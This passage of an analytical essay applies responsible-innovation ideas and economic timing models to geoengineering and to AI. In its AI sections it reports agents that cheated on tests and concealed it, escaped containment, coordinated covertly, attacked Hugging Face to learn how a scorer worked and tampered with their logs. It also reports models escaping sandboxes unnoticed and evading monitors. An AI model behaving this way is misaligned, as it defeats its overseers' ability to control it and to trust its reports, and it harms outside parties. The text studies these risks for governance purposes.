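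The team planned a first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021 to test the equipment without releasing anything. In February the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and several Swedish environmental groups objected, complaining that nobody had consulted them. In March the committee advised the team to wait until it had talked to people in Sweden, and the team agreed. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

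Researchers from the University of Washington met opposition after they had begun an outdoor experiment. In spring 2024 they sprayed a mist of sea salt from the deck of a museum ship in Alameda, California, as part of work on making clouds over the sea more reflective (SRM360, *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda*). The city halted the spraying within weeks, and its council voted in June not to let it resume, although the city's own consultants had found no significant risk to health.

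The physical danger was small in Norfolk, Kiruna and Alameda. Much of the anger was about who had decided and what would come next, questions that a safety assessment alone could not have settled.

Britain returned to outdoor experiments in 2025, when the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, announced 22 projects on cooling the climate within a £56.8 million programme. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes five outdoor experiments. Several of the programme's rules address problems that SPICE ran into. Teams must publish their data and let anyone use their patents for research without paying. ARIA also makes correctability a condition of the grant by requiring that the effects of each experiment fade within 24 hours or be fully reversible.

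ARIA also pays for talks with local people before an experiment. It puts the experiment on hold if local support is insufficient, according to its *Programme oversight + governance*. An independent committee, on which Stilgoe sits, then advises ARIA's chief executive, who makes the decision and must publicly explain any departure from the advice. ARIA now also funds Watson to fly drones through volcanic plumes.

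The first new experiment under these rules involves pumping seawater onto Arctic sea ice in northern Canada, where it freezes and thickens the ice. ARIA's chief executive approved the experiment in a letter dated 18 December, *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), nine days after the committee sent its advice. Work began in January 2026.

The approval depended on an independent check that the project complied with the law, including Indigenous rights. But if the project failed this check, the letter committed ARIA only to a review by its own staff. ARIA has since reported that a Canadian law firm found all the permits in place for 2026. The letter accepted that two Inuit communities had consented, but the national and international Inuit organisations had not yet done so. It asked staff to make their "very best efforts" to consult those organisations before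 the work started.

ARIA has yet to approve any outdoor experiment in Britain. In winter 2027 at the earliest, drones could electrically charge a patch of fog about the size of a football field. Short sprays of seawater could follow in 2028 at the earliest. The SPICE team had planned to fly its balloon about a year after its project began, while ARIA's British teams will wait at least two and a half years. This is slow even compared with the earlier pauses in biology, but the experiments are so small that the delay does little harm unless the knowledge becomes urgent.

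Another group of British residents discussed SRM research in a dialogue whose results came out in 2026. *Broad support for SRM research within bounds, report finds* (Noble, 2026) reports that the 52 participants spent 17 hours on it and heard from 19 specialists, some of them publicly opposed to the research. They broadly supported research as long as it was strictly governed and did not distract from cutting emissions. SRM360 notes that they were keener on computer modelling than on outdoor experiments. The SPICE groups in 2011 were judging one harmless test and this group a whole field, so the results don't mean that opinion has hardened.

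### The European Union tries it at scale

Responsible innovation entered European policy before anyone had agreed on what it meant. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible Research and Innovation*, describe a workshop in Brussels in May 2011 at which a senior European Commission official asked invited experts to help define the term. The official wanted to involve civil society early "to avoid misunderstanding and difficulties afterwards". Owen and colleagues worried about this reasoning, which could apply equally to consulting people about a decision already made. They argued that the public should help choose the purposes of research, and that the approach would lose its point if governments used it to win acceptance for goals they had already set.

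They also suspected that the Commission's motives were mixed. Some officials seemed to share their view, some wanted faster economic growth, and some may have wanted to protect the budget of the Commission's existing programme on science and society.

Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, made responsible research and innovation a theme for every field. The Commission divided the theme into six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access, ethics and governance. A dedicated programme, Science with and for Society, had €462 million, about 0.6 per cent of Horizon 2020's total budget.

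Ordinary projects had much narrower obligations than the theme suggested. Researchers had to make their published papers free to read and pass an ethics check, mainly on matters such as human subjects, animals and personal data. Applicants had to consider whether sex or gender was relevant to their topic. Some calls for proposals asked for public engagement, but most projects did not have to include it. Applicants did not normally have to say what finding or objection would make them change direction. The six keys had no equivalent of responsiveness, the part of the 2013 framework that allows it to influence the direction and pace of innovation.

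The evaluations reflected the keys. The Commission tracked the share of projects in which citizens or civil society groups helped shape the research. A larger monitoring project, MoRRI, developed 36 indicators for comparing member states, including women's share of senior research posts and the proportion of papers that were free to read. Such figures can show that a country's universities are becoming more open or more equal, but not whether any project changed course because of what its researchers heard.

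In a 2020 analysis of the whole programme in *Science*, Novitzky and colleagues found that Horizon 2020 had not consistently integrated ethics, open access, public engagement and the other elements. Their study came out of NewHoRRIzon, an EU-funded project to promote responsible research and innovation, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure.

Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027, has no dedicated successor to Science with and for Society, and responsible research and innovation is no longer a theme for every field. Some of the keys survived separately. Open access rules became stricter, and universities and other public bodies now need a gender equality plan to receive funding. Officials can check both from Brussels. It is much harder to check whether a research team has listened to people and changed its plans, and neither programme had a rule that made funding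 depend on this.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

A smaller line of work tried to influence research while scientists were doing it. Erik Fisher, a social scientist at Arizona State University, had spent about three years in a nanotechnology laboratory in Colorado, discussing everyday decisions with the engineers. In a larger project from 2009, Socio-Technical Integration Research, Fisher and colleagues sent ten doctoral students to laboratories in about ten countries. Each student spent about twelve weeks in each of two laboratories, usually one at home and one abroad.

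The students used the same simple procedure throughout. In regular conversations, a student and a scientist discussed what had prompted a decision the scientist was facing, which considerations mattered, what the alternatives were and what each might lead to. The aim was to raise social and ethical considerations while the scientist could still act on them.

The project reported changes to experimental designs, safety practices and waste disposal. Daan Schuurbiers, who worked in a Dutch and an American laboratory, found that the conversations also led some scientists to question the assumptions behind their field. These results are encouraging but hard to weigh, because the laboratories had agreed to take part and the person who held the conversations usually also judged what the conversations had achieved. Most of the reported changes were to how experiments were done, and a scientist can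 make many such improvements without reconsidering whether to do an experiment or how soon.

A less successful case was SynBERC, a synthetic biology centre led from Berkeley. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow joined at its start in 2006 to work with the biologists on ethics and security. He had a formal role and a share of the funding, but he left the role after several years and later described the biologists as largely indifferent. They could get grants, publish papers and start companies without his help.

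### Power, paperwork and private money

Rabinow's experience fits Genus and Stirling's main complaint about responsible innovation, that its advocates say a lot about learning and dialogue and little about power. Organisers invite the public to discuss a technology while ministers, funders and firms make the important commitments elsewhere, often earlier. Genus and Stirling also find that most of the literature neglects accountability, meaning who must answer for a decision and to whom.

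SPICE is a partial answer, because at least one organisation, the research council, used real power when it refused to release the money. But the council answered more to the government and scientists than to the people in the discussion groups, who could not overrule it. ARIA has gone a little further by publishing its committee's advice and the chief executive's response. People living near a British site will be able to find out why ARIA approved an experiment, and their opposition should put it on hold, but ARIA will judge how much opposition is enough to do so.

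Another common criticism is that responsible innovation turns into paperwork, and much of that criticism applies to Horizon 2020. Defenders can fairly reply that free access to papers and gender equality plans are worth having, and that universities adopted them because a form required it. SPICE's criteria were also a kind of form, but they had force because a panel could find the answers inadequate and the funder would then withhold the money.

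The objection that public funders can influence only the people they fund is harder to answer. SPICE's successors consult local residents, but SRM360 reports that a small American company, Make Sunsets, has been launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide since 2023 and selling "cooling credits" to consumers. According to the newsletter *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, another company, Stardust, raised $60 million and planned airborne experiments for April 2026. Lazard (2026) writes in *Planetary Power* that states and private firms increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage, while governance lags behind.

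Supporters of public research reply that someone without a profit motive has to find out whether these methods work and what harm they do. Symes (2026), in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, argues that without such evidence, the technologies could come into use without fair deliberation or public scrutiny. Symes directs ARIA's programme and has an interest in the argument, which is sound but incomplete. Regulators need evidence to set sensible limits on a private firm, but they also need legal powers over it, which a research grant cannot supply. Fourteen years after Watson cited the lack of international agreements, ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use climate cooling.

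Some firms have let outside researchers try this approach. Steven Flipse and colleagues held laboratory conversations like Fisher's at DSM, a Dutch chemicals and biotechnology company, and found that industrial researchers came to see some social questions as part of their job. But DSM had chosen to admit Flipse's team and could have asked it to leave.

### Applying it to fast AI development

Since 2025, writers who apply responsible innovation to AI have worried mostly about speed. One detailed treatment is *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative. An OpenAI research tool wrote it, and Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, reviewed and edited it. The text considers how responsible innovation would fare in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which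 AI models rapidly improve themselves while companies and countries race to stay ahead.

The report concludes that responsible innovation would not be enough on its own. Ethics boards and public consultations depend on people having time to think and being willing to share what they know, but in the scenario capabilities jump every month and laboratories guard their results. The report therefore turns to stronger measures, such as licences for large training runs and an international inspectorate. It also quotes Philip Inglesant, of the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility, who warned that the AI boom "threatens to run like a steamroller over responsible innovation".

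This conclusion depends partly on the choice of scenario, since almost any consultative process would fail in a world defined by speed and secrecy. But the record of SPICE, a real project, also supports it. The panel met in June 2011, and eleven months later the team had still not cleared the gate for a test involving two bathtubs of water. An AI company can develop and release a new model in less time.

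Consultation need not start again with each model, though. A public body could spend a year working out with citizens and experts which capabilities should trigger a halt and what evidence would end it. Inspectors could then check each new model against those conditions in weeks. The conditions would go out of date as the technology changed, so the body would need, from the start, a procedure for revising them. NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines had no such procedure until NIH revised them in December 1978.

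Funding is the greater difficulty, because the largest AI companies pay for their own research from revenue and private investment. The British research council could stop the balloon test by withholding the money it had promised. A government that wanted similar power over these companies would have to control something else they need, such as licences, computing power or access to a market.

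## How much is known about AI and how entrenched it is

Slowing AI companies through licences or limits on computing power makes sense only if *K*, the date when people know enough to act, comes before *P*, the date when acting becomes too difficult. AI has no single *K* or *P*, because people know a lot about some of its harms and very little about others, and some parts of the industry are much easier to change than others.

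### The evidence dilemma

The governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a regular scientific review of advanced AI. Its first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described an "evidence dilemma". AI sometimes advances so quickly and unexpectedly that policymakers must weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without much scientific evidence. In the second edition (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

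Bengio and colleagues worry about entrenched rules, such as NIH's early recombinant DNA guidelines, whereas Collingridge worried about entrenched technologies. If the evidence dilemma were the only problem, a government could wait, accept some harm and still act as effectively later.

The first edition mentions two ways to make decisions under this uncertainty. One is to trigger specific precautions when new evidence of a risk appears. The other is to require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, which places the burden of the uncertainty on them rather than on the public.

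### Observed, tested and conjectured harms

The table sorts the evidence on five risks. Most of it comes from Bengio and colleagues, who covered research published before December 2025.

| Risk | Observed in the world | Shown in tests | Still conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations | In one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
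| Manipulation | Some cases, not yet widespread | AI-written text can change beliefs as effectively as human writing | Manipulation on a large scale |
| Biological weapons | – | Developers could not rule out that some models would help novices | Whether novices could overcome the practical obstacles |
| Lost jobs | Signs of lower demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing | – | A large fall in employment or wages |
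| Loss of control | Agents broke out of test environments in 2026 | Models exploit loopholes in tests and often recognise that they are being tested | AI that nobody can bring back under control |

Scams and non-consensual sexual imagery are the clearest cases of harm already done. Even for these, nobody has systematic data on how common or serious they are.

AI models often do better on tests than in practical work, so a high score can exaggerate both their usefulness and their danger. But a model that behaves differently when it detects a test can look safer than it is. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models tested on cybersecurity tasks by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

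### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, programs that use a model to carry out many steps without human help. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

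Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Their written reasoning was mostly about how to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The attack did not improve their scores because the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

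The incident showed that agents could pool their work across separate tests and breach two companies' systems without anyone telling them to. The known damage was limited. Agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own customers' data and services were unaffected. OpenAI then delayed some of its training runs and withdrew the research model, which was relatively easy because no customer depended on it.

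The agents first left messages for one another in May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity later that month. But the leaders handling a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. A security alert led to the discovery of the wider activity only on 19 July. As with recombinant DNA, the information problem was partly that one group had not learned what another knew.

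The outside investigation left large gaps because OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded how the behaviour had developed in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI analysed the first question itself, but the investigators did not check that analysis. OpenAI found that training had reinforced increasingly complex cheating, and that agents trained to work together in some settings had begun to do so where they were not supposed to.

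OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. If so, the incident is weak evidence about the products people use every day. But the claim implies that OpenAI had left those safeguards off a powerful model while testing the model's ability to break into computers.

Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that these agents lied but could not rule it out.

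AISI had a similar problem when agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests in response. By the start of October it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring, and it could resume most of its testing. During the pause, AISI had to stop gathering some of the evidence on AI it was set up to collect, because the tests themselves were dangerous.

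### Why knowledge may fall as capability rises

Much of what is known about the July incident comes from the agents' own records. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) points out that these records made the misbehaviour much easier to notice, and that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding what they do. The July agents tried to tamper with their records, but the only successful attempts the investigators saw were small tests. If later models hide their actions better, a similar incident could leave much less evidence.

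Developers use monitors, often other AI models, to read an agent's reasoning or check its actions and stop it before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. The longer a model can work without writing anything down, the less a monitor can learn from what it does write.

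AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all its runs. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. Because AISI told the model to escape, the test does not show how often it would try to in ordinary use.

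OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that monitoring models through their written reasoning will keep getting harder as they become more intelligent. It reports that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without written reasoning. Training by trial and error, and on text written by other models, can also give models more control over what they write. Measures of these two abilities are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

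Collingridge assumed that people learn more about a technology as it spreads. Car exhaust, for example, did not become harder to measure as engines improved. But evidence about one AI model may not apply to the next, which may also be harder to study. *K* could then keep moving further away even as people gain more experience with AI.

Incident counts would also become less reliable. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times a month and monitors catch 85 cases. If a new model misbehaves just as often but monitors catch only 55, recorded incidents fall by about a third while missed incidents triple from 15 to 45.

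Newer models may be safer as well as harder to monitor, as Mills (2026) points out in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. A model that rarely misbehaves needs less monitoring, but developers rely partly on monitoring to show that misbehavior is rare. OpenAI describes monitoring as a core part of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Developers have some choice about whether this knowledge is lost, since OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture make it better at reasoning without writing anything down. Collingridge would probably have advised them to keep the reasoning visible so that mistakes could still be corrected. Competition pushes developers toward hidden reasoning if it is cheaper or more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored, according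 to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

Predictions were also more accurate here than Collingridge would have expected. In May 2026 AISI published a report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight of AI could deteriorate (described in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By December AISI's own tests showed some of that deterioration.

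### How much depends on AI

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are the largest investors in data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they forecast in January. Microsoft cut its latest forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI.

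The four companies have also committed nearly $2.4 trillion to data centres over the coming years, according to IT之家's *数据中心四巨头未来数年将投入2.4万亿美元，豪赌AI基础设施* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

AI has also spread quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that people had adopted AI faster than the personal computer. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10 per cent.

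It is harder to measure how much organisations depend on AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes would hardly miss it, but a company that has reorganised its work around AI agents might struggle without them. In one small example of dependence, Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done the investigation at OpenAI in the time available without AI. Armed forces are becoming customers too. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, though the size of a contract does not show how hard the system would be to replace.

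Many savers are exposed to AI through the stock market. In late 2025 seven large technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Investors do not reward all AI spending equally. 观点网's *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元 今年计划投入7450亿美元* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that strong growth in cloud computing lifted Amazon's and Microsoft's shares in July. Meta's shares fell 8 per cent, partly because the company lacked a clear plan for renting out computing power, according to one asset manager.

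The industry also spends money on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. The AI companies are therefore more divided over regulation than the carmakers of the 1970s, who opposed it almost as a single lobby.

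### Existing models and the race to build stronger ones

These figures combine two kinds of entrenchment: society's dependence on existing AI, and the investments and rivalries that push companies to build stronger models. A government could limit the growth of capabilities without taking away any tool people already use, so the number of users is a poor measure of how disruptive such a limit would be.

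Dependence on AI in general is growing, but individual models are not very entrenched. Companies replace them often, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. Open-weight models are an exception, because their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download and run it. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall these models once they are released, and that their safeguards are easier to remove. For these models, *P* is essentially the release date, so any knowledge that would justify withholding a model has to come before then.

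Data centres can be used both to train stronger AI models and to run existing ones, so their owners can earn money by serving more customers even if nobody trains a stronger model. AI chips become outdated within several years, whereas a nuclear reactor runs for decades, so the industry has to keep renewing a large part of its investment. Changing course costs less at each round of purchases, although the buildings, power connections and long-term contracts last longer than the chips.

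Share prices and political spending are more closely tied to the race. Investors may have paid for growth that depends on much stronger models. If so, a limit on capabilities would cause losses even if every existing service kept running, and those losses would give shareholders, lenders and perhaps governments a reason to oppose the limit. Even without such losses, a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals.

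Parson's classes of risk also apply differently to AI's uses and its development. He put AI among the weakly defined technologies, and its uses still belong there. But frontier development looks more like the physics experiments he considered easier to control. Only a few companies do it, they need large numbers of scarce chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Unlike the physicists, these companies do not depend on public money.

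Concentration makes AI easier to control only while the most dangerous capabilities are limited to frontier models. OpenAI said in August that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as those in the July incident. Controlling the training of new models gives a government little control over capabilities that have already spread.

### Slow adoption or fast self-improvement

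Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who also contributed to the 2026 international review, think there will be more time to learn than such warnings suggest. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting those products adopted across the economy. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

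On this view, AI can progress rapidly in the laboratory without changing society as quickly. People see problems while AI is still spreading, so courts, regulators and companies have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make society more resilient, and they oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few organisations. Some of the evidence supports them. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, even though it has hundreds of millions of users. They also found a persistent gap between models' performance in tests and in real work.

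People who expect recursive self-improvement, the repeated use of AI to build more capable AI, reply that the most important adopters are the AI companies themselves. A company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise.

Faster AI development leaves less time to learn from incidents such as the one in July. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI and the outside investigators published their main findings 38 days later, on 26 August. Such findings can influence the next model if a much stronger one appears every six months, but if one appears every month, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, the company will already have replaced the model they describe.

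The incident is also a problem for the normal-technology view because it happened before the main model involved had any public users. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. Slow adoption gives people time to learn about effects on jobs or personal autonomy, but not about a danger that arises inside a company's research systems.

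Narayanan and Kapoor have a reasonable answer to part of this. They recommend familiar security measures, such as giving each program only the access it needs, and OpenAI is now tightening that kind of control. They also argue that AI research will be limited because some knowledge comes only from trying things in the world. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or, if AI speeds up AI research, accelerate dramatically.

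Better measurements could narrow this disagreement. Outsiders would need to know how much faster research goes when AI does more of it, and how much of the work still has to wait for experiments, chips or human decisions. AI companies have the best data on this, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to withhold important information.

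## Economic models of when to wait and how fast to go

Economists have tried to work out how much it would be worth if slow adoption gave people time to learn about AI. Their conclusions range from adopting AI gradually over decades to launching it almost at once, and a few assumptions explain most of the difference.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Delaying an irreversible step keeps the choice open until people know more, and the value of keeping it open is called option value. Because of this value, a project can look profitable and still be worth postponing. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later made it a standard tool for business investment.

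Suppose a new technology yields 10 in each of two periods if everyone uses it. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case full use also causes a permanent loss of 100. Society can launch it fully, wait one period, or run a trial at one-tenth scale.

| Choice in the first period | If safe (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch fully | 20 | −80 | 0 |
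| Wait, and outside research reveals the truth | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-tenth trial that reveals the truth | 11 | −9 | 7 |

Waiting gives up 10 if the technology is safe but avoids a loss of 80 if it is harmful. Waiting is worth 8 only because someone learns in the meantime whether the technology is harmful. If no one does, launching in the second period is a worse bet than launching in the first, because only one period of benefits offsets the same possible loss. The trial earns 1 in the first period, and if the technology is harmful, it does a tenth of the damage and then stops.

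A real trial may be harder to stop, because users come to depend on the product or copies spread. If *q* is the probability that a harmful trial grows to full use anyway, the trial is worth 7 − 16*q*, because the outcome in that case is −89 instead of −9. The trial is worth running only if *q* is below about 0.44.

In this example, *q*, the chance that a harmful trial cannot be stopped, represents the power half of the control dilemma, and *s*, the chance that outside research finds out during the wait whether the technology is safe, represents the information half. Waiting is worth 8*s*. If trials can always be stopped, waiting is better than a trial only when *s* is above 7/8. If one harmful trial in five cannot be stopped, waiting is better once *s* reaches about 1/2. When *s* is close to zero and *q* is above 0.44, society does best to leave the technology alone, even though it is probably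 safe.

People can change these numbers. For example, designing crippled bacteria, as biologists did at Asilomar, lowers *q*, while releasing an open-weight AI model raises it.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They make four main assumptions:

- Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster.
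- The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and the damage grows with its capability.
- If the disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back.
- People learn simply as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however few sectors use the technology.

If the new technology suits a sector no better or worse than others, the sector should adopt it when:

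*N* − *O* > *h* × [*O*/(*r* − *a*) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *g*)]

The left side is the immediate gain, the output from the new technology (*N*) minus the output from the old (*O*). On the right, *h* is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck for good, which is the old output the sector can no longer return to plus any damage that exceeds the new technology's output. The damage is *d* times output, *r* is the discount rate, and *a* and *g* are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

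Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, with an average wait of 20 years if it is. If it strikes, half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. Adoption should therefore begin slowly and speed up later. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year against 2 per cent for the old one, the whole economy should take about 40 years to adopt it.

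If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The model's most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. The first sectors adopt the faster technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18, so the extra caution comes later, in the riskier sectors. Damage grows with the technology, and growth of 3.8 per cent nearly offsets a discount rate of 4 per cent, so future damage hardly shrinks in present value. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 71 in the slower case and 500 in the faster one.

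That result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 6 per cent, the same formula gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 31 for the slower one, so the paradox disappears. The paradox also disappears in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm. A tax equal to the expected harm to everyone else would correct this, but it would have to differ between sectors. If a regulator cannot set such taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

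The model supports slower adoption but does not directly address slower growth in capability, because the technology in the model improves at the same rate whatever anyone does.

### Learning by use

The economist Joshua Gans changes the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), comparing what he calls "lab learning", which happens without adoption, with learning that comes only from use. In the second case, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

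Gans's model has two periods. Full use brings a benefit *b* each period and, with probability *p*, a larger damage *d*. If people can reverse adoption, a full launch is worth:

*b* − *pd* + *β*(1 − *p*)*b*

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the second-period benefit, discounted by *β*, which society receives only if no harm appeared in the first. Launching is therefore worthwhile while *p* is below (1 + *β*)*b*/(*d* + *βb*). (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff gives a plus.) If the damage is three times the benefit and *β* is 0.9, society should accept up to a 49 per cent chance of harm, compared with 33 per cent if it could learn nothing, because part of the value of launching is finding out whether harm occurs.

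If people cannot reverse adoption, the answer depends on their initial beliefs. The table compares each case with what a planner would do if learning were impossible. An optimist is someone who would launch on present evidence.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn only from use | Go faster | Optimists go slower; pessimists may try a little |
| People learn from outside research | No change | Optimists go slower; pessimists do not change |

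Gans's assumption also makes small trials less useful. In the worked example, a one-tenth trial always revealed the truth. If it found a harm only one time in ten, a trial that found nothing would lower the chance of harm from 20 per cent to 18, far too little to justify a full launch, so the trial would be worth roughly nothing. The Dutch niche trials had the same weakness for effects that appear only with many users.

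Both kinds of learning apply to AI, since tests can reveal dangerous behaviour by agents but not what AI will do to employment. Gans considers outside research most reliable when the process studied works the same way in the world as in the laboratory, and less reliable when people adapt. A government that slowed the development of stronger models but let existing ones spread would keep much of the learning that comes from use.

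*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In the model, a firm can expand a technology but never shrink it. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it either cares less about harm to others or gains more if all goes well. The regulator caps the technology's scale in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees society a better outcome in the worst case. The cap stops a firm from going too fast but lets it go slower. A slower firm may be waiting for bad news that the regulator has not seen, and society gains from its caution.

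This is a strong argument for adjustable limits over fixed ones. But the regulator has to be able to enforce the cap, and it must already know how fast it would go if it controlled the technology itself, so most of the information problem remains.

### Growth against extinction

None of these models says how much risk of a truly final loss is worth running. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, takes up that question and leaves learning out. In Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, society decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by *g* a year but has a chance *x* each year of killing everyone. It should stop when:

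*v* = *g*/*x*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, since people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. The value rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

If AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year with a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, society should continue until *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, measured by *γ*. With *γ* at 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With *γ* at 2, it stops after four and a half years, is 57 per cent richer and has accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly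 risk is 2 per cent, it should not start in either case.

In a second model, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts AI. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

| *γ* | Growth of 10% a year | Immediate infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

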